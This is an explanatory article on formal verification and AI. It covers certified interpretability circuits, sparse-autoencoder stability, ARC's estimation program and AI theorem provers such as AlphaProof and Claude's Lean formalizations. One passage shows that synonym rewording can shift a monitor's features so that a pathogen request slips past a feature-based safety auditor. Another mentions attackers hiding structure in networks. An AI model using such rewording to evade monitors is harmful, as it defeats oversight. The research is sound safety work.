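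The choice of constants can be criticized, since the neurons may never take the value zero in practice. So the researchers also certify circuits against a range of values. The full network and the copied circuit receive different images, and the neurons outside the circuit take the values they have when the full network processes its image. The verifier checks that the circuit gives nearly the right output for every such combination.

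Hadad and colleagues' basic algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time. A component stays out if the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still matches the network. The usual method does the same but checks only sampled inputs. They ran both methods on four sets of images, with 100 circuits each, and then checked how many circuits matched the network throughout the region.

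| Images | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

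The certified circuits all matched the network, as the algorithm's selection method guarantees. The sampled circuits' failures are more informative. Although these circuits had passed the standard test, more than half stopped matching the network somewhere in a small region around the images used to find them. The certified circuits had only a few more components. However, each sampled circuit took less than a third of a second to find, and the networks were small image networks of the kind used in verification competitions.

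### What counts as the smallest circuit?

People usually prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂.

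Any value XORed with itself is 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, and v₆ is always 0. The output is always x₂, as it is for each circuit below.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
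| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

No single component can be removed from the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ without breaking it. Removing only v₂, for example, leaves x₂ XOR x₁, which is wrong. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, because v₁ is correct by itself. An algorithm that tests only single removals can therefore stop at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

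This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks that property, since v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property does hold when a circuit must pass both of their certificates and the ranges of values meet certain conditions. Removing components one at a time then leads to a subset-minimal circuit. To tell how far a circuit is from the smallest one, they use small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one member. No working circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every known group. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly that size, so it was the smallest possible.

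The toy network also has two different circuits that match it on every input, so proving a match doesn't settle which circuit is the explanation. The circuit v₁ copies x₂, while the circuit v₂, v₄ computes x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂, which equals x₂. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists as an open question whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations or expect only one.

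### The sparse stand-ins used for language models

Because single neurons in a language model can be hard to interpret, researchers often train a second network to stand in for part of the model. The stand-in has many more neurons, called features, but only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations at some layer, and a transcoder reproduces the output of a feed-forward layer. Another language model labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it. A claim that a model is "thinking about" the Golden Gate Bridge is often based on a stand-in's features.

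Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these readings are when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. They used stand-ins for five small open models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen were about cultivating germs, but after the researchers replaced words with synonyms, they were about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

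They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, and divided the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list, so identical lists score 1. When they searched for the one-word synonym swap that disrupted the features most, the average score over all layers ranged from 0.37 (about 11 of 20 features shared) to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When another language model rewrote the sentence, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

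Some of this may be correct behavior by the stand-in, because a good stand-in should change if the model itself reacts differently to the new wording. A bad stand-in could also look perfectly stable, for example by always displaying the same harmless features. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how far the stand-in's output can be from that of the layer it replaces. They draw a region around each word and all its synonyms in the numerical space the model uses to represent words. They then build a network that subtracts the stand-in's output from the layer's, and a verifier proves an upper limit on the difference throughout a region at that layer. A separate search for bad inputs gives a lower limit on the largest difference, so the true maximum lies between the two figures.

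In GPT-2, both figures rise in the later layers. A rising limit alone might only mean that the verifier had become less precise, as in the a + b example, but the search also found inputs with increasingly large errors. Ladner and Althoff consider some of the later stand-ins too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully.

They then retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, using the verifier's calculation during training to penalize errors anywhere in the region. The proven limit on the error fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used far fewer features at a time. But they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 whatever synonyms were chosen. They attribute this mainly to the model, whose next-word prediction changed on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. If that is right, a better autoencoder will represent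 the instability more accurately but won't remove it. This instability makes it harder to monitor a model by watching a fixed list of features.

These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The researchers ran sample sentences through the model and drew a region around the results at each layer, so an unsampled sentence might fall outside that region. Ideally, they would start with a region containing all the synonyms and carry it through the model, but the bounds become too loose to be useful, and full models are too large for the verifier. They hope eventually to link the layers by proving that everything one block can output lies within the region certified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region was about five times too small for this.

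Even a complete chain of such proofs would not show that the labels are correct. The verifier compares lists of numbers and does not check whether "pathogen" is the right name for feature 4,012. The stand-in might also have no feature for something dangerous, and then nobody would see it.

### Can proofs reach large models?

People who work on formal verification disagree about what compact proofs mean for large models. Pessimists see the study as close to a negative result, because capable researchers chose about the simplest transformer they could and a task that takes one line of code, yet still had to give up 30 percentage points of accuracy to bring the computation below the cube of the vocabulary size. Some conclude that proving things about the network itself is hopeless, and that formal methods should be used on the ordinary software around an AI system.

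A vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10^14 combinations of three symbols, which large computers could check. The more serious difficulty is that the shortcut relied on a single attention layer that outputs a weighted average. Modern language models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps in between, and nobody has a comparable shortcut for them.

Gross is more hopeful. He told Filan that, in theory, he hadn't yet met "a fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. He thinks the main problem is randomness, and he suggests changing the network to make proofs easier. Further training could suppress noise that has no function. Other noise comes from parts of the network that are useful for something else, so it can't simply be removed. Networks store many things in directions that are almost at right angles, which keeps interference small, but confirming that it is small for random directions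 means comparing every pair. If the directions were arranged systematically, a short argument might cover all the pairs at once.

He was also working on proofs that use a sparse autoencoder trained on all of a model's layers together. Such a proof would assume that the features add up, and then bound how much each pair of features interferes. The computation required would grow with the square of the number of features instead of with the number of possible texts. The work was unfinished when he described it in 2025.

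### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the compact proofs project, drew a different lesson. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because "the notion of proof is too strict." Proving the absence of a pattern is extremely hard. For example, everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because they know of nothing that would favor one digit over another, but nobody has proved it.

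The Center wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. To give a heuristic explanation, a researcher identifies some structure, assumes that everything else is random, and makes a best guess. If someone later discovers more structure, the guess changes. Researchers already reason this way informally. When they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds into another curve detector, they assume, without proving it, that no hidden "anti-curve" neuron cancels it out. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the Center estimated the errors this way instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

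The Center gives up the guarantee that a proof provides. A proven lower limit of 70% on accuracy is a weak statement about a network that is right 99.92% of the time, but no undiscovered structure can make it false. A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has found, including structure that an attacker hid there. The Center hopes to deal with this by searching for structure as it forms during training.

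If an explanation needn't be a proof, we need another way to judge it. The Center proposes surprise accounting, which adds the bits of surprise left in a fact after the explanation to the bits needed for the explanation itself. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. The problem is to explain why.

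| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, like a coin flip that came up heads. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits per output. Stating that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and barely reduces the surprise by itself. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, which takes 7 bits,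 it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half. The last gate therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true, so the outputs carry zero bits of surprise.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof. The intermediate explanations are not proofs, but the one in the second line of the table already removes more than half of the surprise. For a network that has memorized facts, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

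### Estimating what a network does without running it

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as well as sampling does. Sampling, the usual method, runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. The Center conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that makes this possible in the same computing time as sampling.

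Proving that an explanation matches the network matters because it could help estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The overall probability is 10^−18, which is too small to measure by testing. But someone who knew about the three conditions and their independence could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million tests in total.

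The Center expects that only an algorithm will read these explanations, which may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. So even if the program succeeds completely, it might give a safety inspector a trustworthy number, but it won't give them anything as readable as the two-line speed controller.

The Center reported in 2025 that it could match sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then gave a full result for simple layered networks with random weights. Its method follows a probability distribution through the network instead of a range. It tracks each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, how larger groups vary together.

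The a + b example shows why this helps. If every x from 0 to 10 is equally likely, a and b each average 5, with a variance of 8.33. Their covariance, which interval propagation discards, is −8.33 because one falls as the other rises. The variance of the sum s is 8.33 + 8.33 − 2 × 8.33 = 0, so s is always 10.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their method can match the accuracy of sampling with n times less computation, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The theorem assumes a certain class of activation functions and applies when the required error is small. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. It did especially well on rare events. Taking N samples gives almost no information about the probability of events much rarer than one in N. With similar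 computation, the new method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than that to within 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't adapted it to run efficiently on hardware.

The main limitation is that a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and assuming no structure is most likely to work for such a network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The Center expects the next step to be much harder. Training creates relationships among large groups of neurons, and a method that tracks only small groups will miss them. The Center proposes updating the explanation after every training step so that it always shows which relationships to track.

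Some evidence comes from trained networks. The Center has made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *Low probability estimation*, by Jacob Hilton of the Center, describes earlier experiments on small transformers, in which methods that use the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Center, calls its program an "ambitious bet." Hilton thinks understanding a model with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

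## How do machines learn to find proofs, and what have they proved?

Neural networks have become very good at writing proofs, although proving things about large networks is still mostly infeasible. A proof assistant can check any number of attempts automatically, so nobody has to read them during training to see which ones worked.

### Proof search as a game

In Lean, the statement that 0 + n = n for every whole number n needs a proof because Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. The first rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but neither rule directly gives 0 + n = n. The usual proof, by induction, shows that the statement is true for 0, and that if it is true for any number k, it is also true for k + 1.

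```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [← Nat.add_assoc]
    rw [ih]
```

The tactic "rfl" proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing, and "rw" rewrites a goal using a known equation. "Nat.add_assoc" is the library's theorem that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and the arrow means that Lean uses it from right to left. "ih" is the assumption that the statement is true for k.

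| Tactic | Goal before | Goals after |
|---|---|---|
| induction n | 0 + n = n | 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 given ih: 0 + k = k |
| rfl | 0 + 0 = 0 | None |
| rw [← Nat.add_assoc] | 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 |
| rw [ih] | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 | None, since both sides are now k + 1 |

Finding a proof in Lean is a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the list of open goals with their assumptions, and an action is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and either reports an error or returns the new goals. The attempt succeeds when no goals remain and Lean's kernel accepts the finished proof.

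Checking by Lean's kernel provides an unusually good reward because, unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof, however convincing the proof sounds. A model graded by people or other models can learn to write answers that only sound right.

In other ways, proving is harder to learn than chess. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a prover can try any tactic with any theorem in the library, or propose an intermediate claim. A single tactic can also create several goals, all of which the prover must solve. A chess program can keep practicing against itself from the same starting position, but a prover needs a supply of new theorems at the right level of difficulty.

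### Learning from human proofs

Researchers have tried to combine theorem proving with learning since the 1990s. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counted about 2 papers on the subject in 2016 and 45 in 2023. Other branches of formal verification got less attention. Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor (2024) examined 189 studies from 2019 to 2023 for *Application of AI to formal methods* and found a strong focus on theorem proving. A proof assistant's kernel removes most of the tension they had expected between unpredictable AI and a field that depends on rigor.

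One of the first jobs that researchers gave to neural networks was choosing lemmas, the earlier theorems that a proof relies on. The right lemma can make a proof much shorter. If a prover knows that a + b = b + a, it can rewrite 0 + n = n as n + 0 = n, which is true by definition, and skip the induction. (The authors of Lean's library couldn't take this shortcut, because their proof that a + b = b + a uses the fact that 0 + n = n.)

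Lemma selection matters most for fully automatic provers such as E and Vampire, which keep deriving consequences from their starting statements until they reach a proof or run out of time. Every extra lemma adds more consequences to explore, so a library of hundreds of thousands would give them far too many. In 2016, researchers began training networks to take a theorem and a lemma and predict whether the lemma would help. Later networks represented formulas as graphs, which let them ignore differences with no logical meaning. ReProver, a 2023 system for Lean, retrieves lemmas that resemble the current goal.

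Choosing lemmas leaves the steps of the proof to another program, so researchers also trained networks on human proofs to predict tactics. Each step of a proof provides a training example, so the proof above provides four, such as "when the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, use rfl." Some early networks picked a tactic from a fixed list and then filled in its arguments. ASTactic, from 2019, instead built each tactic piece by piece according to a grammar, which allowed combinations that weren't on any list.

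Networks trained this way can only imitate their training data, which is scarce. As late as 2025, Google DeepMind could extract only about 300,000 state-tactic pairs from Lean's Mathlib library. The tactics contained about 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas language models train on trillions.

### Language models, tree search and expert iteration

GPT-f, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2020, treated tactic prediction as ordinary text prediction. The researchers trained a language model on text in which each goal came before the proof step someone had used on it. Given a new goal, the model continued the text with a step. Because it could write any text, it could suggest a formula that appeared nowhere in the goal, which a network choosing from a fixed list could not do.

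A single guess is often wrong, so GPT-f uses its model inside a tree search. The starting goal is the root. The model generates several tactics, the proof assistant runs them, and each one that works adds a branch. The program continues from whichever open state looks most promising. If that branch fails, the program returns to another.

The next idea was to have provers produce their own training data, a method called expert iteration. The model attempts a large set of problems, the proof assistant rejects the failed attempts, and the model trains on the proofs that remain. The improved model then tries the problems again and solves some that were too hard before. People don't have to write any of these proofs, but someone has to supply the problems. Some of the problems must be within the model's reach, because a model that solves nothing in a round gets no new proofs to learn from.

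GPT-f with expert iteration proved 36.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems written for proof assistants. HyperTree Proof Search, published in 2022, trained its model continuously while searching and reached 41.0%. These were among the best results until 2024.

### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same ingredients on a much larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). They modeled it on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

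The system is built around a transformer with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The transformer receives the current goals as Lean displays them, then lists tactics to try and estimates how far away the end of the proof is.

Each tactic subtracts one point, so the shortest proof scores best. When a tactic splits a goal in two, only the longer branch counts toward the score. In the proof that 0 + n = n, the induction is one tactic, its first branch has one and its second has two, so the score is −3 even though the proof has four tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

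The search has to divide its time between tactics that already look good and tactics it has hardly tried. At each state, it follows the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1).

Q is γ^(s − 1), where s is the estimated number of steps left in the proof and γ is a number below 1, so Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. P is the weight the network initially gives the tactic, n is the number of times the search has followed it, N is the total for all tactics at that state, and c controls how much the search explores less-tried tactics.

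Suppose γ is 0.9 and c is 1. Tactic A seems to be 3 steps from the end of the proof, with a preference of 0.6 and 15 visits, so its value is 0.81 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.96. Tactic B seems to be 8 steps from the end, with a preference of 0.3 and one visit, so its value is 0.48 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.08. The search therefore follows B next. If that visit doesn't change the estimate for B, B's value drops to about 0.89 and the search returns to A.

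When a proof needs several open goals to be solved, AlphaProof tends to work on the one that looks hardest. Effort spent on the easy goals is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible. AlphaProof also gets more tactics from the network at states that the search keeps returning to.

### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on the pairs from Mathlib. It did most of its learning afterwards by attempting problems. People had written far too few problems in Lean for this, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of the language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. This model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each.

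Many of the translations were wrong. The final translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students. These errors did little harm here, because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement, and AlphaProof can learn by proving or disproving it. They would be a serious flaw in a tool for checking mathematics.

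A scheduling program chose which problems AlphaProof attempted and randomly selected whether it would look for a proof or a disproof. Problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time got priority over those it always or never solved. The program allowed more search on a problem after repeated failures. Only successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data.

The whole process took a lot of computing power. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the reinforcement learning took another 80,000. Imitating the human proofs in Mathlib took about 10 TPU-days.

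Training made the search more successful and far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more steps.

### Practicing on variants of a hard problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn after it receives the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem, including special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. For 0 + n = n, variants might include 0 + 5 = 5 and 0 + (m + n) = m + n. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more. AlphaProof then runs its usual training process on the variants and the original problem, which produces a copy of the network that specializes in this problem.

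The table shows how results improved with more computation per problem. The Olympiad set contains past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Method and average computation per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
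| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

When given the most computation, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts first translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four asked for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that...", so Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variants of each problem. It solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. A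 separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.

Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. According to Hubert and colleagues, no AI system had reached the level of any medal before. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems, so the comparison favors the machine, which took longer. People also helped write the problems in Lean, but they did not help with the proofs.

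High-school problems have largely stopped being a useful test of formal provers. By 2025, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two systems that write plain-language explanations alongside their Lean code, had reached 80.7% and 88.9% on miniF2F, and AlphaProof's 99.6% leaves almost no room for improvement. The comparison is rough because AlphaProof used a corrected version of the problems. Researchers have since applied provers to whole research papers and some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

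Hubert and colleagues did not expect AlphaProof to handle research mathematics without major changes. Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research also involves inventing definitions and building theories around them.

### Reasoning in words, then translating into Lean

Mathematicians come up with a plan for a proof, explain it in words and formulas, and leave out steps that their readers can fill in. They rarely think in tactics. General-purpose language models became good at working the same way in 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language, without using Lean.

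Researchers had already tried to connect such informal proofs to proof assistants. Li and colleagues describe one method, Draft, Sketch and Prove, in which a language model writes an informal proof and turns it into a formal outline with gaps that automatic provers try to fill. Because the outline fixes the intermediate claims, the provers run several short searches instead of one long one.

By 2026, language models could write the outline and fill in the gaps too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) is a mathematician's first-hand account of this change. In February 2026, translating a research paper into Lean with a language model was difficult and produced very poor code, but within a month Taylor and a collaborator had done it for two of their papers. By November it was much easier, the code was much better, and more than a dozen of their colleagues had done the same.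 One of them, who had never used Lean before March, has since produced several million lines.

Taylor also uses Lean while research is still in progress. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations might have five or six largely independent parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Once Lean has verified a part, the mathematicians can take bigger risks when they build on it.

AlphaProof learned to prove by interacting with Lean, which ran every tactic and determined which attempts the network trained on. A general-purpose model instead learns to reason largely from ordinary text, and from problems whose answers its developers can check by other means, such as comparing final answers with known solutions. Hubert and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is right, but Lean can provide that guarantee afterwards.

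| | AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO | Claude and Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A specialist with 3 billion parameters | A general-purpose language model |
| Source of the overall plan | Search through tactics | A published proof |
| Unit of work | One tactic | A theorem with its supporting lemmas |
| What Lean contributes | Feedback on each tactic, training data and the final check | Exact statements that many agents can share, and a check on each part |

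The newer approach has an advantage on long proofs. A tactic search moves from one open goal to the next without an overall plan, while a model that reasons in words can propose three results from which a theorem should follow, then try to prove them. But the two approaches have more in common than the table suggests, because a language model that writes Lean code also works by trial and error, using error messages to revise its attempts.

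### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. He had announced a proof two years earlier, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize the theorem in Lean. Its members expected the work to take years.

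In August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude did it in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas, according to Anthropic's walk-through.

Dozens of copies of Claude worked as agents in parallel, each writing Lean code and reading the results. Their first attempts went badly because they lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating effectively. Excluding boilerplate code, only about 7% of the finished proof came from those attempts.

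The project succeeded after the agents moved to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. More precisely, the statements form a graph without loops, so no theorem can depend on itself. If theorem T follows from A and B, one agent can prove that it does while two others prove A and B, without reading each other's proofs. The graph also shows which theorems still need a proof, so an agent that has lost track of what it was doing can find useful work.

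Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, which speeds up checking because Lean doesn't have to reprocess a long proof whenever another theorem uses its result. It also stores a description of each statement in ordinary language, which agents can search to find a theorem they need instead of proving it again.

Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof from a published exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, so it did not have to discover the main argument. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the agents which major part to work on next, but otherwise they worked on their own. They had to supply everything that the published proof leaves to the reader or takes from earlier literature, since Lean requires a proof of every step, including those that experts consider obvious.

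The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 per line of the finished proof. A line of code rarely has more than a few dozen tokens, so most of this output must have been reasoning, failed attempts and coordination.

Checking the result also required a powerful computer. Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof. He declined to vouch for it until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

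Smaller projects need far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers took three days and used three ordinary paid Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

### The longest proof in mathematics

An even larger formalization followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company, which builds AI for mathematics, formalized the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families known as groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions.

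The hard part is proving that the list is complete. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so hardly anyone could check all of it. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The published articles contained many small errors, such as typos and missing assumptions, and the formal proof had to depart from them in 34 noteworthy places. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it by another route, which required more than translating English into Lean.

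Axiom also formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work of about 7,500 pages on modern algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, reports that the formalization is about 16 million lines long. The formalized theorems are meant for reuse, so future provers will not have to rebuild that part of mathematics before starting on something new.

### A new theorem: the Riemann hypothesis

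People had already found proofs for both Fermat's Last Theorem and the simple groups, but nobody had one for the Riemann hypothesis until Levent Alpöge and Claude found theirs in the fall of 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how the primes are distributed. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

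*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) breaks the argument into three steps. The first shows that certain sums over the primes stay within an upper limit throughout long stretches of the number line, arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with this limit. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, by which any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right. Since there are no zeros to the right, all the zeros must lie on the line.

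Most of the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Alpöge chose the general approach by analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude did much of the technical work in areas where he was not an expert. Claude suggested applying a construction called a theta lift about √x times in a row, where x is the length of the sum. Alpöge thought that many repetitions would astonish other mathematicians.

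Here Lean was part of the research as well as the final check. According to Anthropic, Claude often formalizes new results while still proving them and uses the partial proofs to test hypotheses, much as it might use a numerical simulation. Finding a false lemma early can save an agent days of work.

Alpöge released only the 17 million lines of Lean, because a version in ordinary mathematical language would have run to over 250,000 pages and been practically unreadable. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a far shorter version, written with Claude's help, that proves the same theorems. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six different kernels, and all of them accepted it.

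Shortening a proof on this scale would normally be risky, because any cut might remove something essential. But when the theorem statements are fixed and a kernel can check the proof, an AI can try any rewrite and discard those that fail.

Some AI-written results come without a formal proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, of which about 45% included some Lean code. Xena reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, which is the sort of mistake a human reader may miss but a kernel would catch.

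### An exact output from an opaque prover

These results depend on formal languages but don't make the learned systems any more transparent. When AlphaProof's network ranks one tactic above another, the ranking comes from 3 billion parameters that nobody has decompiled. The finished Lean proof records which tactics worked, but not why the network tried them.

The provers succeeded without anyone needing to understand how they work internally. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to replace networks with verified software, but the provers of 2026 are still networks, and people rely on the proofs they write. If a company used Claude to prove that its trained speed controller never exceeds 5 near an obstacle, it could likewise trust the theorem even though both Claude and the controller would remain opaque.

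## How far has AI carried the verification of ordinary software?

Human-written programs should be easier to verify than trained networks, because programmers divide them into parts with a purpose. Even so, engineers had verified very few before 2026. CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq (then called Coq), took six person-years and 100,000 lines, as Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues report in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2020). The seL4 operating system has only about 10,000 lines of code, but verifying it took 22 person-years.

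### Why proofs about programs take so much work

The text of a program lists the steps but usually not the reasons they work. Whoever writes the proof has to supply the reasons, and loops cause much of the trouble. Here is a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is 0 or more:

```
i, total = 0, 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + i
```

The claim is that total ends up as n(n + 1)/2. Stepping through the loop can't establish this for every n, because the number of steps depends on n. The proof needs a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. A suitable one here is that total = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n. It has to meet three conditions:

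1. It is true before the loop starts. Both i and total are 0, and 0 × 1/2 = 0.
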